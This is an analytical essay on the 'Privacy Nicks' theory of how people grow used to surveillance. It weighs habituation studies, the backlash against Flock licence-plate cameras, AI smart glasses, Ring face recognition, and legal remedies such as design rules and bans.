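A few researchers have watched people get used to surveillance. Oulasvirta, Pihlajamaa and colleagues (2012), in *Long-term Effects of Ubiquitous Surveillance in the Home*, put cameras and microphones in ten Finnish homes and logged the residents' use of computers, phones, televisions and store loyalty cards. The twelve participants filled in monthly questionnaires and gave interviews after six and twelve months.

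All but one of the participants reported annoyance, concern, anxiety or anger at the surveillance, although nobody suffered anything as severe as depression, according to Aalto University's press release, *Study exposes the negative effects of increasing computerized surveillance* (2012). They found the computer logging as disturbing as the cameras. One household left after six months because it could no longer bear the loss of privacy. Yet the reaction leveled off after about three months, and CNN reported five years later that ten of the twelve said they had got used to being watched.

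That last figure is weaker support for the theory than it looks, because all but one of the participants had also changed how they lived. Some hid from the sensors or gave up a favorite activity, and some went to internet cafés to browse in private. The researchers think the reaction leveled off because these changes had reduced the intrusion to something people could tolerate, though an unexpected social event could upset the arrangement.

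So "getting used to it" here differed from both processes, because people who hid from a camera had neither stopped noticing it nor come to approve of it. Oulasvirta and colleagues write that people can become accustomed to surveillance "even if they oppose it".

A more recent French study found less evasion. Roques, Vidal and colleagues (2025) followed four pairs of students, who took turns living for an academic year in a flat with more than 70 sensors. The students took steps to protect their data at first but eventually stopped, which the researchers attributed to habituation.

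Resignation could produce the same behavior. Roques and colleagues use a distinction from stress research between dealing with the source of a problem and managing one's feelings about it. A student who stops taking precautions may have forgotten about the sensors, or may have decided that precautions are pointless and worrying is unpleasant. Roques and colleagues also discuss "privacy fatigue", in which people tire of protecting themselves. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to ask people what they think as well as watch what they do.

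The two studies covered twenty people in total. The Finns had answered an internet advertisement, so they were probably more tolerant of surveillance than most. A bigger problem for the theory is that both studies used heavy surveillance. They show how people cope with something closer to a chop, but Hartzog, Selinger and Gunawan need to know whether a series of nicks makes people more willing to accept a chop. A direct test would have some households live with a mild device for a year, then offer the same invasive device to them and to a comparison group, and count the refusals in each group.

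Outside the laboratory, people respond to surveillance in different ways. Lorrie Cranor, a computer scientist who studies how people manage their privacy, told CNN that some give up and say "there's nothing you can do". Others avoid social networks or online banking. Most pick a few things to worry about and ignore the rest. CNN also cited Pew Research Center surveys in which nine in ten American adults felt they had lost control of their personal information. Slightly more than half found cameras at work acceptable for the sake of safety, but only about a quarter would accept a thermostat that recorded when they came and went. People seem to judge surveillance by its setting and purpose, so it may be a mistake to look for a general level of tolerance that moves in only one direction.

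### The revolt against Flock

Hartzog and colleagues made one testable forecast. They wrote that people once found security cameras wildly invasive but now find them unremarkable, and that license plate readers were on course to spread in the same way despite opposition at the time.

License plate readers did spread. Conrad and Drake (2026) report in *The Quiet Expansion of Mass Surveillance, and Why Indiana Should Push Back* that Flock Safety, the largest supplier, has between 80,000 and 100,000 cameras in the United States. Flock says its cameras make more than 20 billion scans a month for over 5,000 communities.

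But people still object to surveillance. Jay Stanley, a policy analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union, reports that Austin chose not to renew its contract with Flock and that Denver's city council unanimously rejected one. Richmond stopped sharing its data with a federal agency after learning that the agency had used it for immigration searches without telling the city. According to Pressing Issues' *What the Flock?*, the activist group DeFlock maps the cameras and began a national week of protests and town halls in August 2026. Some people have vandalized the cameras. In another article, Stanley notes that Flock's chief executive has accused the critics of wanting to "normalize lawlessness".

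Selinger and Ramjee (2026), in *Americans Shrugged Off Surveillance. Then Came Flock and Data Centers*, attribute the revolt to salience, meaning that the harms became visible enough that people were less willing to tolerate them. They accept that the more common explanation, anger at technology companies and the government, is partly right, but argue that anger alone doesn't explain why these particular harms began to stand out. They also cite a poll in which 39 percent of Americans said that AI does more harm than good, up from 31 percent a year earlier. The poll wasn't about surveillance, but it fits poorly with the idea that familiarity breeds liking.

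They start from the idea that people get used to a technology by accepting abstract or widely shared harms in exchange for immediate personal benefits. With Flock, the harm became concrete while the promised safety seemed remote. New cameras appeared along roads and near homes, and news reports described police misusing them or arresting the wrong person. In August 2026, for instance, Florida authorities arrested an officer over more than 700 unauthorized searches for his estranged wife's car, Fortune (2026) reported.

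"Privacy Nicks" argues that each new baseline of surveillance makes the next encroachment easier. Selinger and Ramjee still think that nicks dull people's sense of the cumulative damage, but they add that people who have settled into a new baseline give extra weight to new harms that are immediate and concrete. This changes the theory more than it may seem to, because it means that getting used to surveillance can also lead to a backlash.

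The tone has also clearly changed. Hartzog and colleagues wrote that privacy erodes in one direction and that "in the long term, surveillance will win". They said this could be prevented, but mainly by lawmakers. Tech Policy Press, which published the 2026 article, introduced it as an explanation of why normalization isn't inevitable. Much of the resistance the article describes came from residents, protesters and town councils.

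Salience is a somewhat circular explanation, because the best sign that a harm has become salient is that people object to it. The benefits of Flock aren't always abstract, either. Fortune describes how police used it to track down a man in less than a week after a shooting. Other explanations fit the facts about as well. Coin Center, a policy group, points out that people can leave their phones at home but have to display their license plates, so drivers can't opt out. The complaints in Austin and Richmond were largely about immigration enforcement, which suggests that people objected to who was using the data. If that is the main reason, tighter limits on sharing could reduce the opposition without removing the cameras. But the opposition crosses party lines, so dislike of one administration can't fully explain it.

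One possible defense of the original theory is that Flock has grown into a chop, and chops are supposed to provoke people. Flock would certainly qualify based on its cost, power and reach. But the definition is circular again if a nick becomes a chop because the public objects to it.

The revolt is easier to explain if many people had been resigned to surveillance than if they had come to approve of it. Selinger and Ramjee mention research suggesting that people who assumed everyone else accepted the status quo become bolder when they see others resist in public, which could explain how resignation turned into revolt. If so, earlier silence is weak evidence that people had adjusted to surveillance, though "Privacy Nicks" tends to treat it as a sign that they had. The revolt may still fade, as the backlash against the first smart glasses did, leaving the remaining cameras in place.

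## AI monitoring and the limits the authors propose

Cameras that stay in place after a backlash can gain new functions through software. Hartzog and colleagues treat artificial intelligence mainly as a way to make surveillance cheaper, and they expect it to keep lowering the cost of collecting, combining and acting on personal information. They imagine a restaurant whose bigoted staff refuse to serve customers whom a face or voice scanner labels non-binary. The scanner would let the staff discriminate systematically, though they could already discriminate without it.

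### Upgrades and combined records

AI also makes it harder to say when an encroachment happens. A company can sell a camera that only records, then add face recognition years later in an update. Hartzog and colleagues note that a company can now change its service for billions of people overnight. In Volokh's example, the town at least has to decide to buy the upgrade. The owner of a doorbell camera may only have to tap a button, and the people it films have no say. A nick can therefore become a serious intrusion without any new device for people to object to.

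Software can also combine records that reveal little separately. Months of doorbell video used to be fairly harmless because hardly anyone would sit through it. A program that describes and searches video can turn the same recordings into a list of who visited a house and when. This supports the authors' complaint that the law judges one act at a time. But it is also a problem for their own classification, which sorts deployments one by one, because the harm may come from combining several nicks.

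A company can use some people's data to judge others. Suppose volunteers let a company film them driving, and it learns how tired people blink. It can then judge drivers who never volunteered, and refusing to take part wouldn't have protected them. Viljoen, who studies such inferences, calls the relation between a person and the company that collects their data "vertical" and the relations among people who resemble each other "horizontal". A consent form covers only the vertical relation. For Viljoen, the wrong lies largely in the unjust social relations that such data make possible, not only in what happens to the person who supplied it.

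### From Google Glass to AI glasses

Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a camera and a small display, met a public backlash in 2013, and people called its wearers "Glassholes". Hartzog and colleagues think the critics' victory was short-lived because no law followed it. By the time they published, Meta was selling camera glasses with Ray-Ban and Apple had announced a headset. The researchers saw "more hype than horror" in the response and inferred that norms had shifted.

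Sales since then support them. More than seven million people bought Meta's Ray-Ban glasses in 2025, according to TechRadar. Klosowski (2026) adds in *Tech Companies Are Trying to Shift the Entire Concept of Privacy (Again)* that Meta's and Google's glasses can use AI to describe whatever the wearer is looking at, and that an Apple Watch can transcribe or summarize its owner's day.

But people may have objected less to Meta's glasses because they didn't notice them as much. Google Glass was conspicuous, while Meta's glasses look like ordinary ones, and people who don't know they're being filmed haven't accepted it. *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage* (Soares, 2026) cites a study by the German campaign group HateAid in which 65 percent of adults couldn't confidently tell smart glasses from normal ones. Some 61 percent didn't recognize the small white light on Meta's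 glasses as a sign of recording. HateAid isn't a neutral source, since it has filed a criminal complaint against Meta's management.

Face recognition would make the glasses far more powerful. In June 2026, *WIRED* found code for an unreleased face-recognition feature, NameTag, in the phone app for Meta's glasses. The feature appeared to be switched off, and Meta said it was only exploring the technology (Horne, 2026, *Meta’s smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize*). The code was on 50 million phones, and Meta removed it a day after *WIRED*'s report (Constantin, 2026, *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app*). In July, Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, said the company was still exploring several uses for face recognition, including help for visually impaired people (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta CTO confirms facial recognition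 in AI glasses*).

NameTag is close to a textbook case of an upgrade, since customers had already bought the cameras. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, quotes an internal document from 2025 in which Meta planned to launch face recognition "during a dynamic political environment", when its likely critics would be busy with other things. EFF cites the document to show bad faith, but it is also evidence that Meta expected resistance, since a company that believed people had stopped caring would have less reason to wait for a distraction.

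Schools, courts, restaurants and the hacker conference DEF CON have banned smart glasses, according to Ars Technica's *As demand for Meta AI glasses explodes* (2026). In November 2026 the Dutch privacy regulator examined six models and advised consumers, for now, not to buy AI camera glasses for general use. A week later, Soares reports, Dutch groups asked a court in Amsterdam to halt sales of Meta's glasses, with a ruling due by December 24. Hartzog and colleagues had used glasses with a built-in camera as an example of a nick, and wrote that few people would want such things prohibited outright. That judgment now looks wrong, at least in Europe. Millions of people now wear the glasses, but organized opposition has grown too.

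### Ring learns to recognize faces

In December 2025, Ring began offering an AI feature called Familiar Faces in the United States, adding facial recognition to a camera people already knew. Owners can name up to 50 people so that the doorbell can announce who is at the door. The feature is off by default. When it is on, the software has to analyze the faces of others who come into view in order to recognize a friend, including passers-by who have not consented.

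Another feature, Search Party, uses AI to look for lost dogs in video from neighbors' cameras. Ring advertised it during the Super Bowl in February 2026, and many viewers concluded that a network able to find a dog could also find a person. Ring kept its AI features, but within days it and Flock canceled a planned link that would have let police ask Ring owners for video. The companies said the project would have taken more time and resources than expected.

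Searching for lost pets is one of the mildest uses of surveillance, and the company advertising it had sold familiar cameras for years. Under the theory of nicks, people should barely have noticed. Hartzog and colleagues worry that people who have learned to treat slippery slope arguments as fallacies will underestimate surveillance creep, but in this case viewers made the slippery slope argument themselves after a single advertisement.

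### A camera that watches the driver

In 2021 Amazon began putting AI cameras made by Netradyne in its American delivery vans. The cameras film the road and the driver, and the software flags behavior such as tailgating or looking at a phone. Many delivery companies already used dashboard cameras and tracked their vans. The software added constant assessment of the driver, which no manager would have had time to do by watching the video.

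Amazon said that accidents fell by 48 percent in a trial. If the figure is right, that is a large benefit, and other road users share it. But drivers had to sign a form consenting to the collection of biometric data or lose their work, so their signatures are poor evidence that they approved of the cameras or were even resigned to them. They may have signed while intending to fight the cameras later.

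### Why consent and procedure can make things worse

Hartzog and colleagues distrust consent even when people, unlike the van drivers, could safely refuse it. Most data protection law rests on the Fair Information Practices, principles such as notice, access and accuracy. In 1980, the sociologist James Rule and his co-authors called these "efficiency" principles, because organizations could follow them and claim to protect privacy while demanding more and more data. The rules govern how a company processes information, but seldom whether it should process it at all. A company that follows them has legal permission and a good answer to critics.

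The European Union may soon provide an example. Its member states back changes to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, that would explicitly recognize a company's "legitimate interest" as a basis for training AI on personal data. The changes would also drop an unconditional right to object that the European Commission had proposed. As Soares explains, companies could then sometimes continue despite an objection. Someone filmed by a stranger's glasses would have to discover the recording, find out whether a company had trained AI on it, and then contest it. Hardly anyone would complete all these steps, although each looks like a protection.

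In *The Great Scrape* (2025), Hartzog and Daniel Solove argue that scraping, the automated copying of large amounts of data from the internet, violates nearly every principle of privacy law, including consent and limits on reuse. They think AI developers have avoided being held to account largely by acting as if anything publicly available were free to take. "Privacy Nicks" objected mainly to Clearview's matching of faces, but *The Great Scrape* goes further and says that collecting the data needs a justification too. Solove and Hartzog accept that scraping also makes search engines and valuable research possible.

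In *Kafka in the Age of AI and the Futility of Privacy as Control* (2024), Solove and Hartzog draw on Franz Kafka's characters, who submit to authority even when nobody forces them to. They argue that people given control over their data will hand it back, even if companies stop using manipulative designs. They conclude that better consent forms won't be enough and that the law should restrain the organizations that hold the power. "Privacy Nicks" had mostly blamed the volume and vagueness of requests for consent. The Kafka essay is more pessimistic about people, though the protests against Flock and Ring complicate its claim, since people who click "I Agree" without thinking may still turn up at a council meeting.

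Hartzog, Selinger and Gunawan go too far when they write that society would still end up worse off if advocates of consent and warrant rules got everything they wanted. A warrant takes time and labor, which by their own account protect obscurity. Their better point is that each warrant restricts one search while the cameras and databases the search relies on keep growing.

### Protecting collective interests

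Hartzog and colleagues propose that lawmakers protect groups as well as individuals. They borrow law professor Nancy Kim's idea of "collective autonomy", the interest that all members of a society have in a particular right. On this view, the collective interest should take priority over one person's comparable interest when the two conflict. They also suggest that courts recognize social harm as an injury, and that lawmakers replace the *Katz* test with one focused on collective wellbeing or unjust uses of power.

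For smart glasses, this would change who can complain and about what. American consumer law tends to start with the buyer. In March 2026, Gina Bartone and others sued Meta in California over its promise that the glasses were "designed for privacy", and the law firm Barnes & Thornburg asks whose privacy that means. The Dutch case is closer to what the authors want. The organizations that brought it want the court to stop Meta from training AI on recordings of anyone in the Netherlands, whether or not that person notices a camera.

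Such a court could consider a collective harm. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, warns in its *Statement on Smart glasses* (2026) that people may become less spontaneous and more conformist just because someone nearby might be recording, even when they can identify the glasses. No single wearer causes that change, so a lawsuit against one wearer would not address it.

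Supporters of surveillance also appeal to the collective good. A police chief, for example, can say that everyone has an interest in safe streets. Kim's principle partly answers this, because it ranks autonomy against autonomy and doesn't let general welfare override freedom. But being safe from assault is also part of living freely, so judges would still have to weigh that safety against freedom from surveillance. Hartzog's related proposal, a duty of loyalty that companies would owe to people who trust them with data, is hard to apply to bystanders, because someone filmed on the street never trusted Meta with anything. He and Neil Richards try to address this by requiring companies to consider the common good when they work out people's best interests, which is a lot to expect of a company that profits from the data.

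### Regulating design

Most privacy rules govern what people do with a device rather than how it works. Hartzog and colleagues want limits on the tools themselves, including biometric products and cameras made to be hidden in bathrooms. They would also hold companies liable for dangerous designs, as product liability law already does for other goods.

European regulators have called for smart glasses to give clearer warnings through bright lights, audio signals or voice cues, according to Telecompaper's *EU privacy board calls for smart glasses to make clear sign*. But a light is only another form of notice. A bystander has to see it, understand it and then confront a stranger, which EFF points out can easily turn awkward or hostile. Wearers can also remove the light, and Atlantic Council's *Smart glasses are the blind spot in US privacy law* notes that a quick search turns up hundreds of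 tutorials on how to do it.

A rule about what the glasses can do would work better than one about what they signal. Regulators could require a physical shutter or forbid software that identifies strangers. The EDPB moves in this direction by telling makers that, where they control how data is processed, they can't leave their legal duties to the wearer. The GDPR exempts people who film for purely personal purposes, so the maker is often the only party the law applies to.

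Smart glasses could identify strangers while keeping every faceprint on the device, as Face ID does. Storing the data locally protects people from the company, but it doesn't protect a stranger from the person wearing the glasses. The Atlantic Council asks whether existing biometric laws would apply to such glasses, since legislators wrote most of those laws with central databases in mind.

In the United States, design rules also face First Amendment challenges. "Privacy Nicks" praises California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act of 2022, which requires online services to consider children's best interests and set strong privacy defaults. NetChoice, a technology trade group, sued, and a federal judge blocked the act in September 2023. In August 2024 an appeals court agreed that a central part was probably unconstitutional because requiring companies to assess and reduce children's exposure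 to harmful material drew them into judging speech, but it sent the rest back for closer analysis. In March 2025 the judge blocked the whole act again, and California appealed.

The case shows the risk of mixing privacy rules with content rules more than a problem with design rules in general. A rule requiring shutters on cameras, for example, has nothing to do with what anyone says. But the First Amendment often protects recording too, and several federal appeals courts have recognized a right to film the police in public. Rules against identifying people may be legally safer than rules against filming them. In 2021 an Illinois judge let a lawsuit against Clearview proceed, although the company argued that the First Amendment protected its use of public photographs.

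### Bans as a backstop

Hartzog and colleagues most strongly emphasize outright bans on the most dangerous practices, above all face surveillance. They admit that bans are inflexible and politically difficult, and would block some helpful uses. The advantage of a ban is that it still applies no matter how used to surveillance people become.

Bans on the worst practices seem aimed at chops, though, while the theory attributes the normalization of surveillance to nicks. The authors answer that a ban is a backstop, so nicks may continue but can't lead past a certain point. This answer works well for upgrades. If nobody may add face recognition to doorbell cameras, a street full of them can record passersby but not identify them by face. When Ring launched Familiar Faces, it left out Illinois and Texas, which have biometric privacy laws, and Portland, Oregon, which bans private businesses from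 using face recognition in places open to the public. The Illinois law only requires consent, but a doorbell can't easily get consent from everyone who walks past, so this procedural rule worked much like a ban.

A ban works less well for combined records. A search program can look for a red jacket, a limp or a particular car without recognizing a face. If lawmakers ban one technique, others may do the same job, and a ban broad enough to cover them all would forbid a lot of ordinary software.

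Broad limits on small intrusions are a problem because many of these intrusions are useful. The EDPB mentions glasses that warn disabled people of hazards, and face recognition could tell a blind person who has just entered the room. Hartzog and colleagues oppose compromises that fall back on individual control because they think these would undermine the whole effort. This seems too strict for blind users. A law could let glasses describe a scene, or recognize friends who have agreed, and still forbid them to name strangers. Companies would certainly try to stretch such an exception, but opponents could also more easily repeal a ban that takes useful aids away from disabled people.

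Repeal is a real danger because a ban lasts only as long as the legislature supports it. San Francisco barred its police from using face recognition in 2019, and Oakland and Somerville, Massachusetts, soon passed similar bans. Other places have loosened their restrictions. Virginia required special legislative approval for local police to use the technology in 2021, then allowed it under conditions a year later. New Orleans banned it in 2020 and in 2022 let police use it to investigate violent crimes. In 2025 the *Washington Post* reported that the city's police had been getting live alerts from a private network of face recognition cameras, which went well beyond what the 2022 rules allowed. Still, a legislature has to repeal a ban openly, where opponents can see it happening, while judges' views of what is reasonable can change gradually without any vote.

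The EU has gone furthest against databases like Clearview's. Since February 2025, its AI Act has banned AI systems that create or expand face recognition databases through untargeted scraping of images from the internet or security camera footage. The ban depends on how a company gathers faces and what it does with them, so it doesn't cover scraping faces to train software that generates pictures of fictitious people, and it probably wouldn't apply to glasses that recognize only people the wearer has added.
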